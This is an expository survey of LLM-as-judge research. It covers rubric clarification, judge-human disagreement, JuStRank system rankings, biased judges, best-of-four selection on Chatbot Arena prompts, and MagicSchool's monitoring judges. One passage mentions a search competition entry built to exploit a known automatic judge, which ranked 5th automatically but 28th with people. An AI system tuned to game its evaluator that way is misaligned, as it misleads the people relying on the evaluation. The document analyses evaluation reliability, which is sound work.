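The researchers tried this on SummEval, HealthBench and USR, a set of chatbot conversations. They measured agreement among the judges with Krippendorff's alpha, which works much like kappa but allows more than two raters. They aimed for a rise in alpha of at least 0.05 that chance could not easily explain. They measured agreement with people by rank correlation for SummEval and USR, and by macro-F1 for HealthBench.

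| Dataset | Among judges, before | After | With people, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | 0.577 | 0.646 | 0.501 | 0.494 |
| HealthBench | 0.375 | 0.362 | 0.681 | 0.659 |
| USR | 0.659 | 0.685 | 0.730 | 0.735 |

On SummEval, the judges agreed with each other more after the disputed clauses were rewritten, but they did not agree more with the experts. Rewriting the same number of other clauses barely changed the agreement among judges, so the choice of clauses mattered. The method missed its target on HealthBench and USR. The HealthBench test was weak because the method changed only five of the 34 criteria. Those five applied to 15% of the cases, and the method found no suitable examples for any of them.

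Without human labels, the rewriting model can't determine which reading of a clause people intended. Suppose the shop owner's judges disagree about whether "lumens" is jargon. The model might resolve this by adding "units such as lumens count as jargon". The judges would then agree with each other but all be wrong, since she accepts lumens. Han and Kim recommend using the judges' disagreements to find unclear clauses, then using a few human labels or the original instructions to decide what those clauses should mean.

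Clearer criteria would probably do little to reduce the physicians' disagreements. Borgohain and Mariathas found that the wording of the criteria, their length and the length of the response explained only 1.2% of the variation. They did not rewrite any criteria, so an experiment that did could still show a larger effect.

### When judges agree with each other but not with people

Judges can agree because they are right or because they share a mistaken opinion. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared five judges, including GPT-4 and Grok 4, with three human raters on answers in eight Indian languages. The table gives average correlations between pairs.

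| Quality | Two people | Two judges | A judge and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality, which has checkable requirements | 0.474 | 0.530 | 0.418 |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.357 | 0.356 | 0.207 |
| Hallucinations | 0.364 | 0.349 | 0.239 |

The last figure in each row is lower than the other two, and much lower for the two qualities the researchers class as subjective. If judges and people were measuring the same thing with random error, it would fall between the other two. The judges therefore share opinions that the people do not. Most of the gap disappears for task quality, but that is only one checkable rubric.

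The choice of comparison can hide this gap. When the researchers compared the judges with the average of all three raters, the correlation for task quality rose from 0.418 to 0.519, which is higher than the correlation of 0.474 between two people. It rose because an average of three people's ratings is less noisy than one person's, not because the judges had improved.

Adding judges to a panel helps only up to a point. On task quality, two judges together matched the human reference better than another rater did. On linguistic acceptability and hallucinations, the researchers projected that even an unlimited panel of such judges would match it less well than one person. The projected gap for hallucinations is tiny (a correlation of about 0.43 compared with 0.44), so it is weak evidence. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, judges also agreed more with each other than with the human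 labels on all seven test sets with graded levels, though noisy labels could also explain this.

Comparing only verdicts can hide disagreement about the reasons for them. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked at medical answers that both a judge and clinicians had called incomplete. The two fully agreed on what was missing in only 24.6% of cases. For example, the clinician marked one answer about pregnancy incomplete because it lacked a warning about weights that could drop on the abdomen, while the judge did so because it lacked a list of conditions that make exercise unsafe.

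### Noise or legitimate difference

If physicians disagree because of random lapses, collecting more verdicts and taking the majority will bring the labels closer to the truth. But if both verdicts are defensible, a majority vote discards a reasonable answer and counts a judge as wrong for giving it.

There is some evidence for noise. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists re-examined breast biopsies with abnormal-looking cells and repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. Judges are inconsistent too. When Hisada and colleagues had a judge grade the same responses twice on the same criteria, 7.3% of its verdicts changed.

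Other disagreements look legitimate. If a conversation leaves out the patient's age, one physician may imagine a child and another an adult, and both may apply the criterion correctly. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) argues that many texts have several correct ratings, depending on how a rater interprets the instructions. The right verdict can also depend on where the patient lives. One response about chest pain advised calling 119, Japan's ambulance number. It scored 0.84 on the criteria that Hisada and colleagues adapted for Japan, but 0.51 on a direct translation of the original criteria, which required Brazilian emergency numbers.

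Physicians may also differ in how much risk they accept. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), two clinicians graded the same 50 answers, and one passed 52% while the other passed 70%. The strictest of the four judges passed 66%, so it was more lenient than the first clinician and stricter than the second. These two clinicians may be unusual, because physicians in HealthBench's much larger sample showed little consistent difference in leniency.

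Missing context is the best-supported cause of disagreement in HealthBench. This favours the second reading, but most of the disagreement remains unexplained. No physician graded the same case twice, so the data can't show how much of it is noise. Hisada and colleagues resolved every dispute by discussion, but a group can agree on one of two defensible answers as easily as it can correct a mistake.

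The shop owner could have two colleagues each grade the same descriptions twice to learn whether their disagreement on her criteria comes from noise or from different standards. If each colleague changes their own verdicts about as often as the two differ from each other, the disagreement is mostly noise, and adding a third person to grade would help. If each is consistent but they still disagree, she has to decide whose standard she wants and write it into the criterion before she tests a judge.

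## JuStRank and the step from single judgments to rankings of systems

The shop owner can still use a judge that is wrong about a quarter of the texts to choose which of two models should write all 400 descriptions, because errors that affect both models equally largely cancel out. But an equally accurate judge can rank the worse model first if its errors favour that model.

### Random errors and biased errors

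Take two models, A and B, that each answer the same 500 prompts. A's answer is truly better on 300 of them (60%) and B's on the other 200. A judge compares each pair and is right 75% of the time, with every error independent of the others. It credits A with a win when A is better and the judge is right, and also when B is better and the judge is wrong:

A's observed win rate = 0.60 × 0.75 + 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.55

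On average, the errors shrink A's lead without reversing it. A needs more than 250 observed wins to rank first. It gets 275 on average, with a standard deviation of √(500 × 0.75 × 0.25) ≈ 9.7, so the ranking is correct about 99% of the time. With only 50 prompts, it would be correct about 74% of the time, wrong about 16%, and tied otherwise.

Now suppose that the judge likes B's style. It recognises 90% of B's real wins but only 60% of A's. Its overall accuracy barely drops, to 0.60 × 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.90 = 72%, but the ranking changes:

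A's observed win rate = 0.60 × 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.40

Using more prompts only makes the wrong ranking more certain. A has about a 3% chance of coming first by luck with 50 prompts, and practically none with 500. A would have to be better on more than 80% of prompts before this judge ranked it first.

Pass-or-fail verdicts on single texts work the same way. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) points out that if the judge's error rates differ between two models, the measured gap between their pass rates is no longer just a scaled-down version of the real gap. Suppose 80% of model A's descriptions and 70% of model B's avoid jargon. A judge that passes 90% of the jargon-free descriptions and 20% of the others from either model reports pass rates of 76% for A and 69% for B. If it passes only 75% of A's jargon-free descriptions, perhaps because A writes more tersely, A's pass rate falls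 to 64% and B ranks first.

To detect this, the owner has to label descriptions from both models and compare the judge's error rates on the two sets. With about 100 labels per model, she would often notice a gap this wide. She could also use the error rates to correct each model's pass rate, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains.

### Segments and systems in machine translation

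Translation researchers dealt with this problem long before language models became judges. BLEU, which dates from 2002, was designed to score a whole test set. Its original form gives a single sentence zero if it shares no four-word sequence with the reference, however good the translation is. Such unfair scores matter much less when BLEU is calculated over thousands of sentences.

An automatic measure can do well on whole translation systems and poorly on segments, which are usually sentences, so the Conference on Machine Translation tests measures on each separately. Researchers also ranked translation systems by having people choose between two translations. *Correct Looks Better* (Remeli and Hardt, 2026) traces this practice back to 2014. Chatbot leaderboards now use the same approach.

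### How JuStRank tests a judge

Most tests of language model judges looked only at single verdicts. *JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024; conference version 2025) tested how well judges rank systems. It used the 500 prompts of Arena-Hard and the responses of 63 systems, about 32,000 responses in total. Ten language models scored every response in four ways, which made 40 judges. Eight more judges were reward models, which are trained to give a response a single numerical score and are mostly used to train other models.

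To turn a judge's scores into a ranking, the researchers tried the mean, the median, the share of comparisons won, and the Bradley-Terry model. Bradley-Terry gives each system a strength θ and chooses the strengths that best fit the wins and losses:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^(θ_B − θ_A))

If A's strength is 0.4 higher than B's, A should win about 60% of the time.

The reference ranking came from about 300,000 human votes on difficult English prompts in Chatbot Arena, and 59 of the 63 systems appeared in it. The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. If no systems tie, the share of pairs in the wrong order is

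(1 − tau) / 2

The table shows how the way of asking affected the language model judges.

| What the judge returned | Average tau | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| A number from 0 to 100 | 0.75 | 12.5% |
| A label from "very bad" to "very good" | 0.74 | 13% |
| A comparison with an older GPT-4's response | 0.71 | 14.5% |
| The probability of "yes" to "Is this a good response?" | 0.68 | 16% |

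The best judge, Qwen2.5-72B with labels, reached a tau of 0.83, so it put about 145 of the 1,711 pairs of systems in the wrong order. A reward model with 8 billion parameters reached 0.82, compared with 0.81 for Llama 3.1 with 405 billion. All of these judges are now outdated. The votes came from different prompts than the judgments did, which may explain some of the disagreement.

The choice of aggregation made no significant difference in JuStRank, but it can matter with weaker judges. In *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.1 70B score single responses to prompts from AlpacaEval, another benchmark. Averaging the scores gave a rank correlation of 0.56 with Chatbot Arena, while applying Bradley-Terry to the same scores gave 0.88. Smaller open models gave most responses very similar scores, so the averages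 hardly separated the systems. Bradley-Terry kept the small differences by counting which response scored higher on each prompt.

### Decisiveness and bias

Gera and colleagues also looked at how a judge's win rates differ from people's. In one example, people preferred the stronger of two systems about 80% of the time, while Llama 3.1 405B tended to prefer it more than 90% of the time. The researchers call such a judge decisive. They measure decisiveness by fitting a curve from the human win rates to the judge's, with a single parameter, α. At α = 1, the two rates match. At α = 2, the curve is

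judge's win rate = 3x² − 2x³

where x is the human win rate. A human rate of 0.60 becomes 0.65, and 0.80 becomes 0.90.

Random errors would have the opposite effect, since they pull win rates towards 50%. One explanation is that human votes also contain random errors, because they come from many people with different tastes, so a more consistent judge would show wider gaps. Another is that judges recognise the style of strong systems and reward it even when a particular response is no better. The data aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, though the large differences between judges favour the second.

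Decisive judges ranked systems better (a correlation of 0.55 between α and tau). They also need fewer prompts to separate two systems, but their win rates exaggerate the gap. If such a judge prefers one model's descriptions 90% of the time, the owner shouldn't expect her customers to prefer them that often.

JuStRank defines a judge's bias towards a system as how far the judge's win rates for that system lie above or below the human rates, averaged over the system's opponents and corrected for decisiveness. A judge's overall bias is the standard deviation of these values across all systems. Judges with higher overall bias tended to rank systems worse (a correlation of −0.56). Bias and decisiveness were almost unrelated, so a decisive judge may or may not favour particular systems.

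Many judges shared biases. Most of them overrated Athene-70B, which often came first in their rankings. They underrated a 2023 version of GPT-4, which was 27th in the human ranking but had a median rank of 38 among the judges. Shared errors limit panels here too. Han and Kim studied Chatbot Arena votes and found that the majority vote of five judges did no better than the best single judge.

### Choosing a judge by its accuracy on single texts

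People who need a judge to rank systems often pick one that scores well on a benchmark of single decisions. Gera and colleagues compared their results with RewardBench, where a judge picks the better of two responses, and found that judges with higher accuracy on RewardBench were not always better at ranking systems. The comparison is imperfect because the prompts differed slightly and developers of reward models may have tuned them to do well on RewardBench.

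Gao and colleagues ran a cleaner test with 12 judges and one set of human preferences. They first ordered the judges by how often each picked the response that people preferred. They then used the same preferences to rank the systems, and ordered the judges by how closely each reproduced that ranking. The two orders differed substantially, even though the prompts, responses and human labels were identical. But the order based on system rankings was very similar to the one from a separate test with other prompts and systems.

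Accuracy on single texts is still informative, since a judge at chance level cannot rank anything. But it does not measure how the judge's errors are distributed across systems. A judge can also rank systems well and still choose badly between answers to the same prompt.

The choice of prompts also affects how closely a judge's ranking matches Chatbot Arena's. Qwen2.5-72B's ranking had a correlation of 0.49 with Chatbot Arena on AlpacaEval but 0.84 on Arena-Hard. For a fixed number of comparisons, Gao and colleagues recommend using more prompts rather than comparing more pairs of systems on each one. The shop owner would therefore learn more from 200 products with one description per model than from 50 products with four per model.

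### Stable rankings from unreliable labels

In research on search engines, a label records whether a document is relevant to a query. People can label only some of the documents, so researchers must decide how to handle the rest. In *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs*, Gienapp, Potthast and colleagues (2025) kept 256 human labels per query and filled in the others in several ways. They then ranked search systems and compared this ranking with the one from human labels alone. In the table, systems are ranked by the share of relevant documents among their top 50 results. Agreement between rankings is measured with Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 means chance-level agreement.

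| Labels for the remaining documents | Agreement with people | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| All marked irrelevant | −0.34 | 0.70 |
| Prompted language models | 0.32 to 0.58 | 0.85 to 0.90 |
| A small classifier trained for each query | 0.81 to 0.88 | 0.98 to 0.99 |

The labels behind the 0.70 correlation came from a common shortcut, marking every document irrelevant, rather than from a judge. The shortcut cannot separate any two systems by itself, so the information in that ranking must come from the human labels that the researchers kept. The 0.70 therefore doesn't prove that a judge's terrible labels can produce a decent ranking. On a stricter measure of the top ten results, the shortcut's correlation fell to 0.33.

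The language models called far more documents relevant than people did, but they were about equally lenient with every system, so the ranking of the systems mostly stayed the same. Still, the classifiers' better labels also gave better rankings.

In *LexRubric*, the benchmark of Chinese legal tasks, the judge model also agreed with experts more closely on rankings of systems than on single verdicts. The benchmark has 649 questions and 12,337 criteria written by legal experts, with points from −10 to 10. Three experts checked the verdicts of the judge, Qwen3.6-27B, on six models' answers to 50 questions. The judge agreed with them on 79.4% of criteria (a kappa of 0.589). In ranking the six models, the judge and an expert put 90% of pairs in the same order on average (a tau of 0.80).

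Rankings from different judges agreed even more closely. With 18 models, replacing the judge with GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.6 or GPT-5 reversed the order of only one or two of the 153 pairs. The ranking therefore doesn't depend on one judge's biases, though it could still reflect a bias the judges share. The models were also easy to tell apart, with scores ranging from 5.7% to 75.2%.

Much of the stability comes from the large number of verdicts. If one verdict in five were wrong at random, as in the HealthBench example, the errors over 12,337 equally weighted criteria would add noise with a standard deviation of about 0.4 percentage points to a model's score. On a single question with 19 criteria, the average in *LexRubric*, the standard deviation would be about 9 percentage points.

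### Systems of similar quality

A high rank correlation is easier to reach when the systems differ widely in quality. Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025), in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, point out that adding very good and very bad systems to a test can raise the correlation even if the judge cannot separate the best ones. In practice, people usually compare a few good systems or two versions of one system. In the paper's search experiments, judges had trouble detecting small differences between systems that were statistically significant with human labels.

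Gao and colleagues measured this effect by leaving out pairs of systems that were far apart in the human ranking, as well as pairs that people could not reliably separate. Each remaining pair therefore had a better and a worse system. For systems within about 40 rating points of each other on Chatbot Arena, GPT-4o's tau on AlpacaEval fell by about 0.25, which means that roughly an additional one in eight pairs was in the wrong order.

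On Chatbot Arena's scale, a 40-point gap means that people prefer the better system in about 56% of comparisons that aren't ties. At that win rate, an unbiased judge that is right 75% of the time would still rank the two systems correctly in about 93% of tests with 500 prompts. But a slight bias can reverse the ranking. If the judge recognises 72% of the better system's wins and 79% of the other's, the worse system comes first, even though the judge is still right 75% of the time.

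The top three models in *LexRubric* are effectively tied. Kimi K2.6 scored 75.21% and Qwen3.6-Max-Preview 75.12%, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference of −1.06 to 1.25 points. This interval shows how much the result could change with other questions of the same kind, but it does not account for a judge that consistently favours one of the models. Such a judge can put two systems in the wrong order even when the interval for their difference excludes zero.

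Balog and colleagues found that language model judges were significantly biased towards search systems that use a language model to order their results. They also describe an entry in a search competition that its makers designed to exploit a publicly known automatic judge. The entry came 5th in the automatic ranking and 28th when people assessed the results.

### Whether preferred models are also more accurate

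Both JuStRank and the study by Gao and colleagues use human preference as the ground truth, but people may prefer a wrong answer that reads well. Remeli and Hardt therefore checked rankings against correct answers. They had 10 to 27 models write free-text answers to each of five benchmarks with known answers, covering subjects such as school mathematics and graduate-level science. A judge saw two answers at a time, without the correct one, and chose the one it was more confident was right. They then used the Bradley-Terry method to rank the models from these choices.

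With the small open model GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, this ranking put only 6% to 9% of pairs in a different order from the ranking by accuracy on four of the benchmarks. On the fifth, SimpleQA, which asks for obscure facts, it put 20% in a different order. The judge could answer only 4.9% of those questions itself. When it marked each answer as correct or incorrect, 38% of pairs were in the wrong order. Comparing answers also worked better than marking them one at a time for two of the three other weak judges. With o3, which answered 59% of the questions correctly, the two methods did about equally well.

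A judge that cannot check an answer may still rank the models that wrote the answers, partly because it responds to things that go along with accuracy. In about 58% of the comparisons, both answers were right or both were wrong, so correctness could not decide the choice. Yet a ranking from those comparisons alone had a tau of 0.68.

One cue was repetition. Weaker models often failed to stop after the final answer and repeated parts of it. Remeli and Hardt added such repetition to one answer in pairs where both answers were correct or both were wrong. The chance that o3 chose the first answer fell from 65% to 29% when they added it to the first answer, and rose to 81% when they added it to the second. When only one answer was correct, repetition had no clear effect.

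Such cues help only when they correlate with quality. A model trained to stop repeating itself would rise in the ranking even if it became no more accurate. The researchers didn't test models deliberately tuned to win comparisons.

Correcting for length, formatting and the judge's preference for its own model family changed the rankings only slightly. That may not hold for open-ended writing, which has no correct answer to outweigh style. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested 15 judges and found a strong preference for long texts among cheap models but none among the most capable ones. An owner who uses a cheap judge should check whether the winning model simply writes longer descriptions.

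The agreement with accuracy also depends somewhat on which models the researchers compared. They removed models whose accuracy was within one percentage point of another model's, about 22% of the models on average. They report that this had a limited effect, but it makes the test less informative about models with similar accuracy.

The model that ranks first may still not be good enough, just as the better of two drafts may not be. Before the shop owner lets the winner write the catalogue, she needs to know what share of its descriptions meet her criteria, which a win rate doesn't measure.

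## A Chatbot Arena test of choosing the best of four answers

The shop owner could have a model write four descriptions of the camping lantern, let a judge score each one, and publish the one with the highest score. This is best-of-n selection with n = 4. Scoring errors on single texts can cancel out when she compares two models over a whole catalogue, but here each product's description depends on one choice among four drafts.

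*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) tested choosing the best of four answers on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. For each prompt, two answers came from Llama 3.3 70B with the same instructions, one from that model with different instructions, and one from a larger Llama model. According to the paper, GPT-5 scored each answer separately from 0 to 100. The scoring prompt named four broad criteria (helpfulness, accuracy, clarity and completeness) and asked for a number without an explanation.

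The answers came with reference scores from 0 to 1 that determined which one counted as best. The paper does not say who or what assigned these scores. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) had earlier used what appear to be the same answers, with GPT-5's ratings as the reference. If the scores are also the same, this test measures agreement with GPT-5 rather than with people.

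### Measuring the gain over a random choice

Recovery is the judge's gain over a random choice, as a share of the largest possible gain:

recovery = (judge's average − random average) / (best possible average − random average)

Each average is the mean reference score of the chosen answers. A recovery of 0% is no better than picking at random, and 100% means always picking the best answer.

In the paper's example, four answers have values of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A random choice has an expected value of 0.7425, so the most a judge can add is 0.1575. If the judge gives all four the same score, the choice is random and recovery is 0%. If it ties only the best two for first place, the expected value is 0.80 and recovery is 0.0575 / 0.1575, or about 37%. If it confidently picks the second-best answer, recovery is −27%, because 0.70 is below the random average.

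In the main test, the judge did only slightly better than chance:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Correlation with the reference, all answers together | 0.47 |
| Correlation with the reference, within a prompt | 0.27 |
| Recovery | 21.0% |
| Best answer chosen | 31.6% (25% by chance) |
| Pairs of answers to one prompt with the same score | 66.5% |

The judge used only about 20 of the 101 possible scores. The reference scores tied in 16.1% of pairs, so most of the judge's ties were between answers that the reference scored differently. When neither gave a tie, the two agreed on the better answer 67.6% of the time.

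### Differences between prompts and within them

A correlation of 0.47 looks moderately good, but most of it comes from something that does not help with the choice. Each score has two parts:

score = average for the prompt + this answer's deviation from that average

Some prompts are easy, and all four answers score well. Others are vague or too hard for any of the models, and all four score badly. A judge that detects this will agree with the reference on each prompt's average score, but which answer wins depends only on how far each answer's score is from that average.

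Take two invented prompts with two answers each:

| Answer | Reference score | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| Easy prompt, answer A | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Easy prompt, answer B | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Hard prompt, answer A | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Hard prompt, answer B | 0.30 | 0.40 |

The correlation over all four answers is 0.92, yet the judge picks the worse answer both times.

In Landesberg's data, differences between prompts account for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% in the reference scores. The answers to any one prompt were fairly similar, partly because three of the four came from the same model. The remaining shares, 26% and 19%, show how much the deviations contribute to the overall correlation:

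√(0.26 × 0.19) × 0.27 ≈ 0.06

So only about 0.06 of the overall correlation of 0.47 comes from telling apart answers to the same prompt. With the same variance shares, a judge that could not do this would have an overall correlation of about 0.41, and one that did it perfectly would reach about 0.63.

Rescaling the scores does not help either. Landesberg adjusted five judges' scores to fit the reference scale without changing their order. This raised the overall correlation by about 23% on average but left recovery almost unchanged, because the same answer still came first.

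Easy comparisons can also make a judge look better than it is. The dataset has a fifth answer to each prompt, which a model wrote to be deliberately bad. Including it raised the overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%, although the judge was no better at separating the other four. *From Scores to Signs* (Sood, 2026) reports a similar case in a small public sample from the 2025 paper. The judge, GPT-4.1-nano, was right on 84.6% of the 26 same-prompt pairs that it did not tie. It was right on all 18 pairs that included a deliberately bad answer, but on only four of the other eight.

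### Comparing two answers directly

A judge that scores two drafts 85 each may still pick one as better when it is given both together. Landesberg tested this on 7,000 pairs of answers, reportedly with the same judge.

| | Separate scores | Direct comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Ties | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Agreement with the reference when neither tied | 75.2% | 81.1% |
| Recovery, choosing the better of two | 21.1% | 61.2% |

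When separate scores tied but the reference had a preference, the judge almost always chose one answer in a direct comparison, and it was right 78.5% of the time. These pairs include 500 easy controls with a deliberately bad answer, which inflate both recovery figures. The controls can't explain the whole gain, because even if both methods got every control right, direct comparison would have recovered at least half of the possible gain on the other pairs, assuming separate scores did no worse than chance there.

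Choosing among four answers gave mixed results. On 3,741 prompts, counting wins in the available comparisons raised recovery from 20.7% to 51.3%, but almost none of the prompts had all six possible comparisons. In a stricter test, the judge compared every pair, and recovery went down:

| Judge | Prompts | Separate scores | All six comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 100 | 26.2% | 12.3% |
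| GPT-5 | 40 | 79.8% | 68.6% |

The comparisons also used more than twice as much text. With so few prompts, both drops could be due to chance, but the test showed no sign of the large gain seen with pairs.

Direct comparison can also bring ties back. If each comparison runs in both orders, a judge that picks whichever answer comes first votes once for each answer, which is a tie. In tests with a Qwen judge, *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) found that making the judge's calls less random produced more of these ties. Changing only the rule for counting ties shifted the estimated effect on accuracy by 9.84 percentage points. Anyone who reports the accuracy of such a judge should state how they counted ties.

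### Other judges and a doubt about the main result

Landesberg repeated the test of separate scores with five other judges on 500 of the prompts. All of them are now superseded.

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within a prompt | Ties | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 25% | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 60% | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 58% | 43.6% |
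| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 55% | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 61% | 18.6% |

Every judge's correlation was higher overall than within a prompt, but the size of the problem varied widely among judges. GPT-5.2 did best, recovering more than two-thirds of the possible gain. Its lead may be partly due to the reference scores, if GPT-5, a closely related model, assigned them.

The main result for GPT-5 is hard to reconcile with these figures. If GPT-5 assigned the reference scores, it agreed with its own ratings far less than GPT-5.2 did. Its recovery was also 21.0% in the main test but 79.8% on the 40 prompts of the stricter test, a difference too large to be chance. A possible explanation is that the main test used scores from GPT-4.1-nano, the judge in the 2025 paper. Sood found that 61% of that model's scores in the public sample were exactly 0.85, which would produce many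 ties. Landesberg's paper does not confirm such a mix-up, but the 21.0% is better read as the result of a weak judge than as a measure of GPT-5's ability. If there was a mix-up, part of the gain from direct comparison would also come from switching to a stronger judge.

The gap between the two correlations does not depend on these reference scores. On 512 mathematics problems, where each answer is either right or wrong, the overall correlation was 0.38, the correlation within a problem was 0.30, and recovery was about 30%.

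The test closest to what the shop owner would do had only 24 prompts, each with four answers from one model under the same instructions. GPT-4.1 mini's scores had an overall correlation of 0.70 with GPT-5.2's, but recovery was 2.2%, though 24 prompts are too few for a reliable estimate. Drafts from one model are often similar, which makes them harder to rank but also makes a wrong choice matter less.

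### Averaging scores and adding criteria

Averaging several scores for each answer can also break ties. When Landesberg averaged five scores per answer on 500 prompts, the share of prompts with a tie for first place fell from 99% to 29%. Accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%, so most of the broken ties did not lead to a better choice. Rescoring the two leading answers only when their scores were close gave 51.0% accuracy with fewer than eight calls per prompt instead of 20.

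Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, found a larger effect on RewardBench 2, where a judge must pick the one correct answer out of four. They work for Composo AI, which sells evaluation tools. They also tested adding one sentence to the prompt to tell the judge what mattered for that type of question. The table shows GPT-5.4's results on about 1,750 questions.

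| Method | Accuracy | Ties |
|---|---|---|
| One score, general prompt | 71.7% | 20.4% |
| One score, with a criterion | 74.7% | 17.4% |
| Average of eight scores | 81.5% | 4.5% |
| Average of eight, with a criterion | 83.6% | 3.2% |

Lail and Markham counted every tie as an error. Breaking ties at random could have gained the first method up to 10 points. Much of the benefit of averaging may therefore come from breaking ties, whether or not it breaks them correctly. Averaging three scores per answer gave most of the gain.

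The added criterion raised accuracy most in mathematics (by 12 points), where it covered the reasoning, the steps and the final answer. It did not help with instructions about format and length, where accuracy went from 34.0% to 32.1%, a difference within the noise.

*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* tested selection with a detailed rubric, rather than one sentence, for each of 400 medical and scientific questions. Two small models wrote the answers, and a judge used the rubric to give each answer one overall score. On a 100-point scale, the selected answers scored 7.8 points higher than a single answer when the judge chose from four, and 17.2 points higher when it chose from 40. Selection improved scores in all 32 combinations of writer, judge, subject and number of answers.

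These results show that a judge with a rubric can choose well, but they do not show that the rubric is why, because the researchers did not test the same judges without it. The final grader used the same rubrics, so answers scored well for meeting those criteria, whether or not a reader would have preferred them. This matters less to the shop owner, who wants her own criteria met.

In *RubricBench* (2026), models choosing between two answers did worse with rubrics they had written themselves than with rubrics written by people, and giving them more computation did not close the gap. The owner should therefore write the criteria herself, or at least correct the ones a model suggests.

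### Selecting, revising and training

The shop owner can test her judge on sets of four drafts from the model she uses, without adding bad ones. She picks the best draft in each set before seeing the scores, then counts how often the judge agrees. With 50 products, a judge choosing at random would usually agree with her 13% to 37% of the time. A judge that agrees half the time would clearly beat chance. She would need several hundred products to tell a judge that agrees 32% of the time from a random one.

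Choosing between an old draft and its revision is the same kind of choice. If both score 85, she can't tell from the scores whether the revision is better, and she should compare the two directly in both orders or average several scores for each. Scores for different products are a poor guide to which descriptions need revising. If she revises every description that scores below 80, she may mostly pick products that are hard to describe rather than drafts that could be much better.

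She might also want to check the judge's least certain choices by hand. In Landesberg's data, the gap between the two highest scores was nearly always zero, so it did not help find them. The variation in an answer's score over five runs was more useful, and correlated at 0.26 with how much a better choice would have gained.

Training on a judge's scores also depends on how scores differ between answers to the same prompt, though Landesberg did not test training. In GRPO, a common training method, a model writes several answers to each prompt and learns from the differences in their scores. If all the answers get the same score, the model learns nothing from that prompt.

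*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* measured such ties in groups of eight answers. When the judge gave a true-or-false verdict on each criterion in a separate call, 26% to 38% of the pairs in a group had the same total score, and in 3% to 8% of groups, all eight answers had the same score. When Qwen2.5-3B, a small judge, assessed the whole rubric in one call, all eight answers tied in up to 34% of groups.

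Scoring each criterion from 0 to 10 instead of true or false reduced tied pairs in all eight settings. Models trained on these scores did better than those trained on true-or-false verdicts in 10 of 16 comparisons, including seven of the eight with the stronger judge, GPT-OSS-20B. However, that judge's 0-to-10 scores matched the reference labels less well than its true-or-false verdicts did.

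## MagicSchool's monitoring and the cost of acting on single flags

A company that monitors an AI service uses judges to find the few bad messages among many good ones, and someone then has to act on each flag. MagicSchool sells AI tools to schools, including lesson planners, student chatbots and writing feedback, which handle millions of messages a month. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company checks test messages and samples of real ones with 21 judges, each of which looks for one kind of failure.

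| Group | Examples of failures |
|---|---|
| Critical | Mishandling a student's crisis, discriminatory framing, false facts |
| Tone and role | Excessive praise, imitating human feelings |
| Educational value | Giving away answers, language above the student's level |
| Output quality | Responses that break off, mathematical errors |

Each judge returns a pass or a fail with a reason. Staff read the flagged messages and may then change a prompt or a product. The judges do not block anything, and a separate system alerts teachers when a student types something worrying.

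Over time, most flags came to be false alarms. When a second model re-examined about 140,000 failures from six months of monitoring, it agreed with only 6% of them. The second model can also be wrong, but such low agreement gives staff little reason to trust a flag. When a vendor upgraded the model behind the factual accuracy judge, the pass rate fell from 97% to 11% in a day, and staff had to investigate to confirm that the messages had not become worse.

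### Three changes to the judges

The team made three changes:

1. **Repeated runs.** Most judges now assess a message up to three, four or five times, and flag it only if every run fails it. The process stops at the first pass, so a good message usually costs little more than one run. Messages with split verdicts go on a separate, less urgent list.
2. **A model for each criterion.** Claude Sonnet 4.5 handles most judgments about tone, writing and teaching. GPT-5.4 handles most of those about structure and mathematics, and the cheaper Haiku 4.5 runs one judge.
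3. **Softer rubrics.** Depending on the judge, a message now fails only if the fault is unambiguous, if it dominates the response, or if the response as a whole shows it. Previously, a single item on a checklist could be enough.

The old rubric for excessive praise failed responses that contained three phrases of praise in a short span, so a warm reply that also corrected the student's work could fail. The new rubric fails a response only if it contains at least five such phrases and the praise visibly displaces the teaching.

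Rohlfs and colleagues did not test each change separately, but their records suggest that the rubrics mattered most. Five judges still run only once, so repetition cannot explain their improvement. One of them, which checks reading level, went from flagging 11.3% of test responses to flagging none.

Flagging a message only when all five runs fail it can also miss real failures. If each run had an independent 90% chance of catching a failure, all five would catch it only 59% of the time. The team therefore needed to check that the judges still caught serious failures.

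### Two synthetic test sets

The first test set has 2,482 responses that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote to difficult invented prompts. The researchers used it to measure how often the judges flag something, and did not label every response. The second has 570 egregious failures that people had reviewed, with 12 to 79 for each judge. In one failure, a student's essay mentions thoughts of self-harm and the response comments only on the writing.

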